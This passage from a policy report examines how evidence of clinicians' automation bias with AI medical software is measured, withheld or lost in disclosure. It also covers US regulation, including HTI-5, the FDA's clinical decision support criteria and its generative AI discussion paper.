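Rebecca Mathias and colleagues tried to bring these risks into the existing process in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their products. They drew on usability and safety standards, regulatory guidelines, research on AI in healthcare, and discussions with clinical, regulatory and human-factors experts. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists the guide's seven risks. Two of them are automation bias and deskilling, and the other five are:

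- **Misinterpretation:** users misunderstand an output, partly because they can't see how the system produced it.
- **Miscalibrated trust:** users rely on the system too much or ignore relevant recommendations.
- **Technostress:** the technology puts users under strain.
- **Indication creep:** use spreads beyond the purpose the manufacturer originally intended.
- **Changes and modes:** users make errors because the system has changed or is operating in a different mode.

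Separating automation bias from miscalibrated trust is useful because they require different evidence. A questionnaire can show that clinicians overrate a product, but it may not detect automation bias, because some clinicians follow wrong advice from a system they say they distrust, as GPs did in Goddard's study.

The guide makes seven recommendations that manufacturers can work into documents they already produce. They can define the users, the context and the division of tasks between human and system in the use specification. They can include clear outputs, training and a safe fallback for system failure as controls in the risk analysis, then check them in usability tests. After sale, the guide recommends that manufacturers systematically monitor usage patterns, misuse and over-reliance, and tell users about changes to the system.

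This approach spares manufacturers a separate file for AI, which makes them more likely to adopt it. Its weakness is that the recommendations are deliberately general. A company could list automation bias in its risk analysis and name training as the control without ever showing users a wrong output in training or testing. There is no evidence yet that following the recommendations reduces over-reliance. The researchers plan to test and refine them in pilot projects with real devices.

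### What the public can see

Outsiders see little of the evidence manufacturers hold about how their devices affect users. In the US, the main public source is the summary that accompanies a device's clearance. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined these summaries for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. According to the summaries, 208 devices (29%) had clinical testing of some kind, 33 (5%) had prospective testing, and only 56 (8%) were tested with a human in the loop. Some of the devices had less need for a reader study because they only measure an organ or move urgent scans up a queue, and so don't suggest a diagnosis in the way others do.

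Usability evidence is also scarce. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords related to trustworthy AI, followed by a manual review. After excluding 586 summaries with no relevant evidence, it found usability evidence in 136 of the remaining 519 (26.2%), or about 12% of all the summaries. Among the 519, the share fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. Much of the evidence was a statement of compliance with standards such as IEC 62366, with few descriptions of how clinicians responded to the AI. Only 43 of the 519 (8.3%) had evidence of traceability, which includes logging.

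Japanese manufacturers publish more about the physicians who use their software. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products approved in Japan by the end of 2024. Twelve inserts reported tests of physicians with and without the software, and the other eight reported only the software's own performance. One of the twelve, for a fetal heart ultrasound product, describes a test with 44 physicians. Their sensitivity rose from 73.6% to 78.4% with AI and their specificity from 79.1% to 86.5%, and the insert gives separate figures for specialists and residents. These figures are still averages over all cases, so a buyer can't tell how the physicians did when the software was wrong.

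The US and Japanese audits recorded whether manufacturers reported tests with clinicians, but not whether they reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. A manufacturer can't report how accurate clinicians are when the software is wrong if it hasn't tested clinicians with the software. If the radiology audit is accurate, at most about 8% of the summaries it examined could contain that figure, and the true share is probably much lower.

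Evidence on what happens to patients is rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked them by hand, and searched the medical database PubMed for publications. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three (0.2%) to trials whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. (The paper's own breakdown classes four of the 34 as retrospective, so 30 may be a better count of the prospective ones.)

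The paper's title says that three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", a stronger claim than its method can support. The search could miss trials that the FDA summary didn't cite, including any that independent researchers began after clearance. It could also miss manufacturers' unpublished studies, and some summaries weren't available in full. The count also doesn't measure how much manufacturers know about automation bias. It usually excludes reader studies of past scans, and a trial can, like MASAI, show that patients benefit overall without revealing how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

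### Withheld or never gathered

A missing result in a public summary can mean that the manufacturer has kept the evidence to itself or that it has none. Salih and colleagues warn that a gap in a summary doesn't prove non-compliance, because they had no access to confidential submissions or manufacturers' internal documents.

Manufacturers that haven't tested a device clinically are unlikely to have measured how it affects clinicians' diagnoses, though they may have run usability tests. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a review of 903 AI devices similarly found that 24% had not gone through a clinical performance study.

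A manufacturer may also have the data but never have done the analysis. A company with a reader study may have calculated only the overall accuracy it needed for clearance. It could truthfully say it has no figure for automation bias, even though it could calculate one from its own data. A request for "any evidence of automation bias" might therefore produce nothing. The company would find it harder to avoid a request for clinicians' accuracy on the cases the software got wrong.

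Manufacturers can fairly cite confidentiality for withholding design details or a full risk-management file, which could help competitors. But a short table of clinicians' results reveals little about how the software works, so confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold it. The Japanese inserts already include results with and without AI.

Cost is a stronger reason for not measuring the effect when the manufacturer would have to run a new study. Strigini and Gadala point out that testing how users' behaviour changes over time is difficult and may be too expensive. Trials in working hospitals are harder still because, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, they have to fit local workflows and different record systems, and the software may be obsolete by the time they finish. Companies also have little financial incentive to run them, because investors reward clearance and insurers often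 pay for cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes. These obstacles don't apply to reanalysing a reader study that the manufacturer has already paid for.

Manufacturers can also argue that the result depends on the hospital. This is partly true, since hospitals differ in when they show clinicians the output, and a single published rate could mislead buyers. But accuracy also varies between hospitals, and manufacturers publish it. They could also publish readers' accuracy when the AI is wrong, along with the number of wrong outputs, the readers' experience and when the output appeared. A hospital could then judge how closely the test resembled its own practice.

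## How does that information reach the clinician?

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier worked example has found that, on the cases its software gets wrong, clinicians are right 62% of the time without the software and 40% with it. To reach a clinician, that finding may have to pass through a regulator's public summary, the instructions for use, a model card (a short standard description of an AI model), sales and contract documents, a hospital committee, a training session and the on-screen text. At nearly every stage, someone rewrites the information for a different reader, usually in less space.

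The finding can disappear along the way without anyone writing anything false. The wording in this table is invented to show how.

| Stage | Possible wording | What is left of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's file | "Accuracy when the software is wrong: 62% unaided, 40% aided" | All of it |
| Public summary | "Average accuracy rose from 80% to 89.5%" | Nothing |
| Instructions for use | "Not a substitute for clinical judgement" | A hint that the software makes mistakes |
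| Model card | "The model was right in 90% of test cases" | How often clinicians will see a wrong output |
| Sales brochure | "Improves accuracy by 9.5 points" | Nothing |
| Committee minutes | "Approved, subject to clinician review" | An assumption that the finding undermines |
| Training slide | "Always check the output" | Advice, without the reason for it |
| Screen | "AI-generated result" | Nothing |

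A careful buyer can't work backwards from the average. If the software is right in 90% of cases and aided clinicians are right in 89.5%, then:

0.9 × accuracy when the software is right + 0.1 × accuracy when it is wrong = 89.5%

Clinicians would produce that average if they were right 99.4% of the time when the software was correct and never when it was wrong, or if they were right 88.3% of the time when it was correct and always when it was wrong. Even when a manufacturer publishes both the software's accuracy and the clinicians' average, the clinicians' accuracy when the software is wrong could therefore be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

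### Public summaries and instructions for use

A public summary explains why a regulator allowed a product onto the market. In the US, it usually describes the device, its intended use and the tests that supported the application, so a manufacturer naturally reports the overall result that won clearance. Instructions for use go to the customer and give more practical detail, including who should use the product, how to operate it, and its warnings and limitations. EU law has its own requirements for these instructions.

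The public documents for two products discussed earlier provide only part of this information. For the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the FDA named over-reliance as a risk to health and listed labelling among the measures against it. A hospital that reads this learns that the risk exists, but not how often clinicians follow a wrong score. The Japanese package insert for fetal heart ultrasound software gives physicians' sensitivity and specificity with and without AI, but only as averages over all cases, so none of its figures measure over-reliance.

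A generic line such as "not a substitute for clinical judgement" is less informative than either. It applies equally whether users catch nine in ten of a product's errors or one in ten. One test for such a line is whether a competitor could print it unchanged. The line may still matter in a dispute over responsibility, because it assigns the final decision to the clinician, but it gives the clinician no reason to doubt any particular output.

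To quantify automation bias in its disclosure, a manufacturer has to report how accurate clinicians are when the software's output is wrong, how accurate they are on the same cases without the software, and how many cases both figures are based on.

### The FDA's draft model card

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a more standard format in a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs and outputs, the data the developer used, the model's performance and its known limitations. It includes an example model card and an example public summary that contains one. Including the card in the public summary matters for hospitals because they can read the summary before they buy, but may not see the full instructions until later.

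A manufacturer could put the 62% and 40% figures under performance or limitations. It could also fill in both headings with only the results of testing the software alone. The draft has a separate appendix on usability evaluation, and a company that treats usability and model performance as separate subjects could easily leave the combined result out of the card.

The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA marked the draft as not for implementation. It was still a draft on 2 May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026), a guide for device companies.

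### Source attributes under HTI-1

For one group of tools, US rules also required the information to be available inside the software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to join some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified record system.

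ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in January 2024, added requirements for predictive decision support, such as tools that warn of sepsis or estimate a patient's chance of readmission. From the start of 2025, developers of certified systems that included such tools had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a healthcare blog, summarises these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

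Users had to be able to record and change source attributes as well as read them. A hospital that measured how its nurses responded to false sepsis alerts could therefore have stored the result beside the developer's figures, where the tool's next reviewer would find it.

HTI-1 did not specifically require developers to report how accurate clinicians were when the tool was wrong. A developer could mention over-reliance under known risks, but could also fill in every field while reporting only the model's performance. The rule also left out much of the market. Record-system developers complained that they faced strict requirements while other technology companies selling similar tools did not.

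### The repeal under HTI-5

In December 2025, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule known as HTI-5 that would remove the source attributes and the risk-management requirement (ASTP/ONC, 2025). The office said developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It also said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the requirements had improved care. It argued that the requirements were holding back innovation and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order on AI.

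In 2024 the office estimated that greater transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. By the end of 2025 it had concluded that those benefits weren't appearing.

The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and removed both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. The main criterion for decision support remains, so certified record systems must still support predictive tools, but their developers will no longer have to supply the information about those tools.

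ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but cut only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that the office kept its baseline requirements for usability and quality management. ONC removed the source attributes even though, according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on them opposed their removal.

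The $1.55 billion in the headline is the estimated saving from the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give healthcare providers more choice. More choice helps a hospital only if it can tell the products apart, and the source attributes were one way to do that.

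Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's remaining argument that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. That leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Some of those tools must meet separate information conditions to stay outside that review, but those conditions do not amount to a standard label that every buyer can find in the same place.

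### Whether anyone reads it

The evidence that clinicians ignored the source attributes is thin, though the conclusion is plausible. It comes partly from developers, who wanted the requirement removed, and partly from the lack of published evidence that clinicians used the attributes, less than a year after the first systems went into use. Any record of who opened the attributes would be in the logs of developers and hospitals, which rarely publish such data. Page-view counts from a few large developers would have been much better evidence.

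Low readership among clinicians would also be a poor measure of the label's value. Nonalgorithmic cites some commenters who argued that its real readers were the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Suppose five people at a hospital with 2,000 clinicians read a label once, and then reject a poor sepsis model or require nurses to assess patients before seeing its score. Their decision would affect the care of every patient the tool would have scored. ONC said it had no evidence that administrators used the attributes either, but a hospital can take longer than a year to review and replace a tool.

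The experiments described earlier give better evidence about people who definitely received the information. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning, so reading and understanding a label may not help a clinician much when judging a single output.

Clinicians can also misread on-screen text. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, some apparently misread the message "the model defers to you", even after ticking a box to confirm that they understood what it didn't mean. Users who acknowledge a warning have received it, but they may still apply it incorrectly.

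### From the contract to the screen

Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital will often have to ask the supplier for this information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital would have to add its own request about automation bias, since the attributes never specifically covered how accurate clinicians are when the model's output is wrong. Large health systems may have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small practice that buys a standard package probably doesn't.

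The request also has to come before the hospital signs a contract, while it can still compare products or refuse one. Afterwards, its governance committee may only be able to decide how staff will use a product someone else has chosen. If the committee receives only a brochure and an average accuracy figure, it has no reason to question the assumption that clinicians will catch the product's errors.

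Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep records of overridden alerts and reversed outputs, and gives an example from insurance. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, so the reviewers reversed about 58% of the decisions not to approve. The public learned this from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The figures don't cover requests that the AI approved wrongly, so even good records of human review can miss errors that nobody challenges.

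Training is the last chance to explain the finding properly. A trainer who has the manufacturer's figures could show staff several of the software's actual errors, ask them to judge the cases, and then reveal how clinicians in the study did. A session that covered only how to operate the software would omit the finding, and a slide advising users to check every output would not explain why they should. Temporary staff and people who join later would need the same session, or only the first group would learn of the finding.

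Every user sees the screen, but it has the least room. A permanent notice that the software makes mistakes looks the same whether the output is right or wrong, and users will probably stop noticing it. Reliable signals about the individual case, if the manufacturer has them, would be a better use of the space.

### A specimen disclosure

The following sample text is for an imaginary product. It uses the percentages from the worked example and assumes a study of ten clinicians and 200 cases.

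> **Clinicians' accuracy when this software is right and wrong**
>
> Ten clinicians judged 200 past cases with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, seeing its output from the start when they used it. On the 180 cases the software got right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 82% without it to 95% with it. On the 20 cases it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 62% to 40%. Over all cases, accuracy rose from 80% to 89.5%. At these rates, in 1,000 similar cases, clinicians would make about 117 more correct decisions where the software is right and 22 fewer where it is wrong. The results for wrong outputs are imprecise because they come from only 20 cases. The manufacturer has not tested whether clinicians do better if they record their own opinion first.

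A real disclosure should also give confidence intervals, describe the clinicians' experience and separate missed disease from false alarms. A hospital worried about missed cancers needs to know whether clinicians mostly overlooked cancers or sent healthy patients for more tests in the 22 lost decisions.

The full text would fit in the instructions for use, a model card or a contract. For a training slide or a help page, the manufacturer could shorten it to one sentence: "On cases this software got wrong, clinicians were right 40% of the time with it and 62% without it." Unlike the generic line, that sentence would be false for most competitors' products. Whether it would make clinicians more careful is unknown, because participants in the experiments on warnings learned about the software's errors but not about how other users had responded to them.

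## What do US regulators expect before sale?

A US manufacturer's duties before sale depend first on whether its software is legally a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer usually needs the FDA's authorisation and has to submit evidence about the product. If the software is non-device clinical decision support, the manufacturer can sell it without submitting anything. The FDA considers automation bias, among other factors, when deciding which software counts as a device.

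### The four criteria

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excludes a software function from the definition of a device if the manufacturer intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
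3. to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

The software must meet all four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from it risks selling an unauthorised device.

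Most of the products in the experiments described earlier fail the first criterion. Software that reads mammograms, chest X-rays or ECGs, or looks for polyps in live video, analyses images or signals, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output. The FDA also counts repeated measurements as a pattern. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information under the second criterion, but software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the first.

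Under the third criterion, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. A prioritised list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion, but software that advises patients or their carers does not, because they aren't health care professionals. Drug-interaction warnings and reminders about preventive care can meet all four criteria, so a prescriber may rely on an alert system that the FDA has never reviewed.

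The health secretary can bring an excluded software function back under device law on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and allow a period for comment.

### Automation bias and independent review

The FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It reasons that in an emergency a clinician doesn't have time to consider other information, so automation bias increases and independent review becomes unrealistic. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the criterion, whatever information comes with it. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, but says much less about how that affects whether the software meets the criterion.

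Several of the FDA's examples come in pairs that show how much urgency matters:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during the operation or hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

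An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device function, even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

Software can fail the fourth criterion even when the clinician has plenty of time. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The software is still a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which inputs it uses, how independent the training and validation data were, or which variables drove a recommendation. In another FDA example, software that ranks treatments for depression fails because the clinician can't see the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking or which studies best match the patient.

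A developer can therefore keep some products outside device regulation by disclosing more about them. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling supply:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs the software needs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data, the results of validation studies, and any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies widely;
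- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

Developers can use another approach if it also enables independent review. The FDA advises them to start with the information that matters most to the decision and make further detail available, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

Nothing on this list covers how clinicians perform when the software is wrong. The validation results concern the algorithm and its recommendations. The manufacturer in the earlier worked example could supply every item without mentioning that, when the software is wrong, its users do worse than they would without it.

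The FDA says that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to check that they meet the criterion, but it doesn't say which cases or what the test should include. If a developer asked ten clinicians to find and explain the basis for a recommendation and all ten succeeded, that would show that they can review the basis when asked, but not that they do so at work.

The statute's fourth criterion depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, not on how clinicians use it. A product can therefore meet the criterion and still have users who rely on it heavily, even when they can check its recommendations. The nurse in the Dilantin case checked the record and still followed the display, and heatmaps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model's output.

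### What changed from the 2022 version

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias under the third criterion. It reasoned that people were more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options, and that urgency increased this risk. Software that gave one specific output or supported a time-critical decision therefore failed the criterion. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output. As a result, many simple calculators became devices.

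The 2026 version moved automation bias to the fourth criterion and dropped the claim about single answers. Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion: the software is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against it. The agency could reverse this policy without a new law.

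The 29 January version corrected the one from three weeks earlier by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions left over from before the move. Several of the examples at the end still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", without distinguishing between the two.

The new policy on single recommendations is also hard to apply to software that makes mistakes. In one of the FDA's examples, the software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but in practice the software itself has to estimate how probable they are. If it wrongly rates the correct diagnosis as highly improbable, the clinician sees only a wrong diagnosis, whereas a list might have included the right one. The FDA says the clinician should review, revise and finalise the output, but automation bias makes clinicians less likely to catch the error when they do.

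### Objections from both directions

Developers attacked the 2022 guidance as too strict. In 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw it. The legal objection is that none of the four criteria Congress wrote mentions automation bias, urgency or the number of recommendations. The 2026 version partly meets this objection. The third criterion is about whether software gives recommendations, and a single urgent one still counts. The fourth is about whether clinicians rely primarily on the software, so evidence about over-reliance is clearly relevant.

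The FDA offers very little of that evidence. Its only reference for automation bias is a six-page paper on time-critical decision support that M. L. Cummings presented at an aeronautics institute conference in 2004. The agency cites no study of clinicians, although researchers have since published many of the experiments described earlier, including some that used products the FDA regulates.

The fourth criterion depends largely on urgency, so the thin evidence matters most there. A developer could fairly ask why the FDA treats the effect of time pressure as established. A safety advocate could point out that clinicians also follow wrong advice when they aren't rushed, as Goddard's GPs did without any added time pressure. Although urgency is a good reason to regulate some software, its absence doesn't justify assuming that clinicians will catch the software's errors.

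The FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations could also lead to more automation bias. The 2022 reasoning is plausible, since a list at least reminds the clinician that there are alternatives. Neither that reasoning nor the more permissive assumption that replaced it was based on good clinical evidence.

### Human-factors evidence for devices

Device manufacturers face more demanding requirements, though these do not necessarily address automation bias. The FDA reports authorising about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most went through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk products, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

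On 29 May 2026 the FDA finalised its guidance on how much usability evidence these applications should contain, and it began applying the guidance on 1 August. The official notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), describes the guidance as non-binding. The guidance covers only what manufacturers should send to the agency, while an older document covers how to carry out the usability-engineering process.

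The manufacturer works through four decision points:

- **A:** Is this a change to an existing device, or a new device with an interface like that of one the manufacturer already sells? If so, it goes to B. Otherwise it goes to C.
- **B:** Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If nothing does, the application falls into Category 1. Otherwise it goes to C.
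- **C:** Does a new device involve critical tasks, or does a modified one add or affect any? If not, the application falls into Category 2. Otherwise it goes to D.
- **D:** Should the manufacturer submit new validation data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards? If not, the application falls into Category 2. If so, it falls into Category 3.

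Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, the slides for an FDA briefing, define a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if a user performed it wrongly or not at all. They list what each category calls for:

| Category | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
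| 2 | The same, plus a description of the users, uses and interface, known problems, and reasons for not submitting validation data |
| 3 | A full report with the use-related risk analysis and results of human-factors validation |

Decision point D leaves the most room for judgement. The FDA added risk-based factors to the guidance after comments on a 2022 draft, but it gives no formula for weighing them. A simple blood lancet with a retracting blade falls into Category 2, even though its use involves critical tasks, because similar products have a long history. An implanted drug pump whose controller gets a new touchscreen falls into Category 3. In the FDA's transcript of the briefing (2026), published under the same title, Maiorana declined to define a "complex" interface and said that features such as AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word means.

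The notice, the slides and the transcript don't mention automation bias. Whether a manufacturer tests for it under this framework depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the user's tasks. For example, some software marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. If the manufacturer lists the task as "notice the box on the screen", the possible error is failing to see the box, and a test with correct boxes is enough. If it lists the task as "decide whether the marked area is a polyp, and keep searching where there is no box", the possible errors include believing a false mark and missing an unmarked cancer. This second task is clearly critical, and a convincing test of it has to include wrong outputs from the software.

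The FDA's template for the risk analysis has a column for how the manufacturer will check each safeguard, with a simulated scenario and a "knowledge task" as examples. In a knowledge task, the user answers a question, such as what to do when the software misses something. The choice of test matters because clinicians could answer perfectly and still follow a wrong output in a simulation.

One of the FDA's examples shows how automation bias can escape attention. A manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, but not the interface, users, training or labelling. The FDA puts this change in Category 1, and its sample wording for the application states that, because the interface is unchanged, "no additional human factors test data is provided".

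A new algorithm can change how people use the same screen. Suppose the old version produced 100 wrong outputs in 1,000 cases and clinicians accepted 60 of them. The new version produces only 80, but clinicians trust it more and accept 64 of them. Clinicians now act on slightly more errors, even though the software has improved. A better algorithm will often reduce harm overall, but an unchanged interface doesn't show that clinicians rely on the software to the same degree as before.

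The category affects only the paperwork. At the briefing, Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same validation testing standard as a similar Category 3 device. Manufacturers must also include usability requirements in the design process under the FDA's quality-system rules. The agency recommends that they keep human-factors records whether or not they submit them. A company may therefore hold evidence about over-reliance that the FDA never sees and that can't appear in the agency's public summary.

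### The 2025 draft on AI-enabled software

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which contains the model card discussed earlier, deals with usability more directly. Its human-factors recommendations mainly concern whether users can find, understand and apply the information they need to use the device. The guidance treats missing or unclear information as a risk, and usability testing as a way to check that the labelling and on-screen information control that risk.

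A comprehension test would catch some causes of over-reliance, such as a clinician mistaking a risk score of 80 for an 80% probability of disease, which might lead them to trust the score too much. It wouldn't identify a clinician who understands the score but doesn't check the patient's record.

The draft was still not final in May 2026. Manufacturers can use it to anticipate reviewers' questions but have no duty to follow it.

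### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including large language models. The accompanying web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change in policy, and the agency hasn't addressed whether it has the legal power to adopt the ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA had received more than 500 comments by then or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

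Formal rules for generative AI devices could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, individual authorisations set the precedents, and there are few so far for generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, cites UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025. UpDoc used a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol underneath, which may explain why the two sources differ.

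#### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function on two axes. The first is what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing action (such as a risk score for a future heart attack), directing action (such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care), acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

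The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if both act with the same degree of independence.

The FDA wants to judge the first axis, how directive an output is, by substance rather than wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions.

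The FDA is also considering whether the same output is riskier when a generalist uses it than when a specialist does. The earlier evidence supports that idea, since non-specialists are among the clinicians who most often agree with wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA sees this question as consistent with the independent-review criterion for non-device CDS. But the discussion paper doesn't change that criterion, and Covington notes that the paper doesn't help developers decide whether a particular generative AI function is a device.

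Automation bias is a problem for the first axis. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz compares the framework to ordinary risk management: as software becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm. Supervised action therefore ranks below autonomous action, but the size of the gap depends on how many errors the supervisor catches. A manufacturer that claims the lower rating should have to show how well supervision works for its product.

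#### Testing the software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to evaluation before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished product, not just the underlying language model, on a set of benchmarks, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. The amount of evidence would depend on the product's risk.

Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, covering safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different conditions and patients, and the behaviour of software that carries out multi-step tasks. It puts automation bias under "communication and comprehension", along with health literacy, empathy and coercive language. This placement is odd because benchmarks are non-clinical tests of the product, so they can measure whether its answers are misleadingly persuasive, but not how often a doctor accepts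 them. Under another element, false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. This could reduce one likely cause of over-reliance, although a calm, well-hedged answer can also be wrong.

Clinical confirmation could come closer to measuring the effect. The FDA describes five approaches, which differ greatly in what they could reveal about automation bias:

| Approach | Could it reveal automation bias? |
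|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs | Only if clinicians also judge the cases with and without the output |
| Shadow deployment, in which the software runs during care but nobody acts on its output | No, but it can find cases that clinicians get right unaided and the software gets wrong |
| Simulated encounters with trained actors | Yes, if clinicians use the software and some outputs are wrong |
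| Clinicians' review of outputs from real cases | Probably not, because the reviewers are looking for errors |
| Prospective study, sometimes randomised | Yes, with an unaided comparison and separate results for wrong outputs |

Shadow deployment would be a particularly useful first step because it would give a manufacturer real errors from its own product, along with the decisions clinicians made without seeing them. The manufacturer could then show the same errors to other clinicians in a simulation, instead of planting errors that may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

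According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also notes in the discussion paper that for some products it may be right to evaluate the "human-AI team" as a unit. It asks whether manufacturers should sometimes compare performance with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a clinician's unaided judgement. That comparison would reveal automation bias only if manufacturers also reported results separately for cases where the software was wrong.

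Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how to set requirements for software whose output varies, even though a manufacturer needs requirements before it can decide what counts as passing a test. The same problem applies to reliance, because nobody has established how many wrong outputs clinicians may accept before a product fails. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't matched levels of evidence to the different parts of its risk grid.

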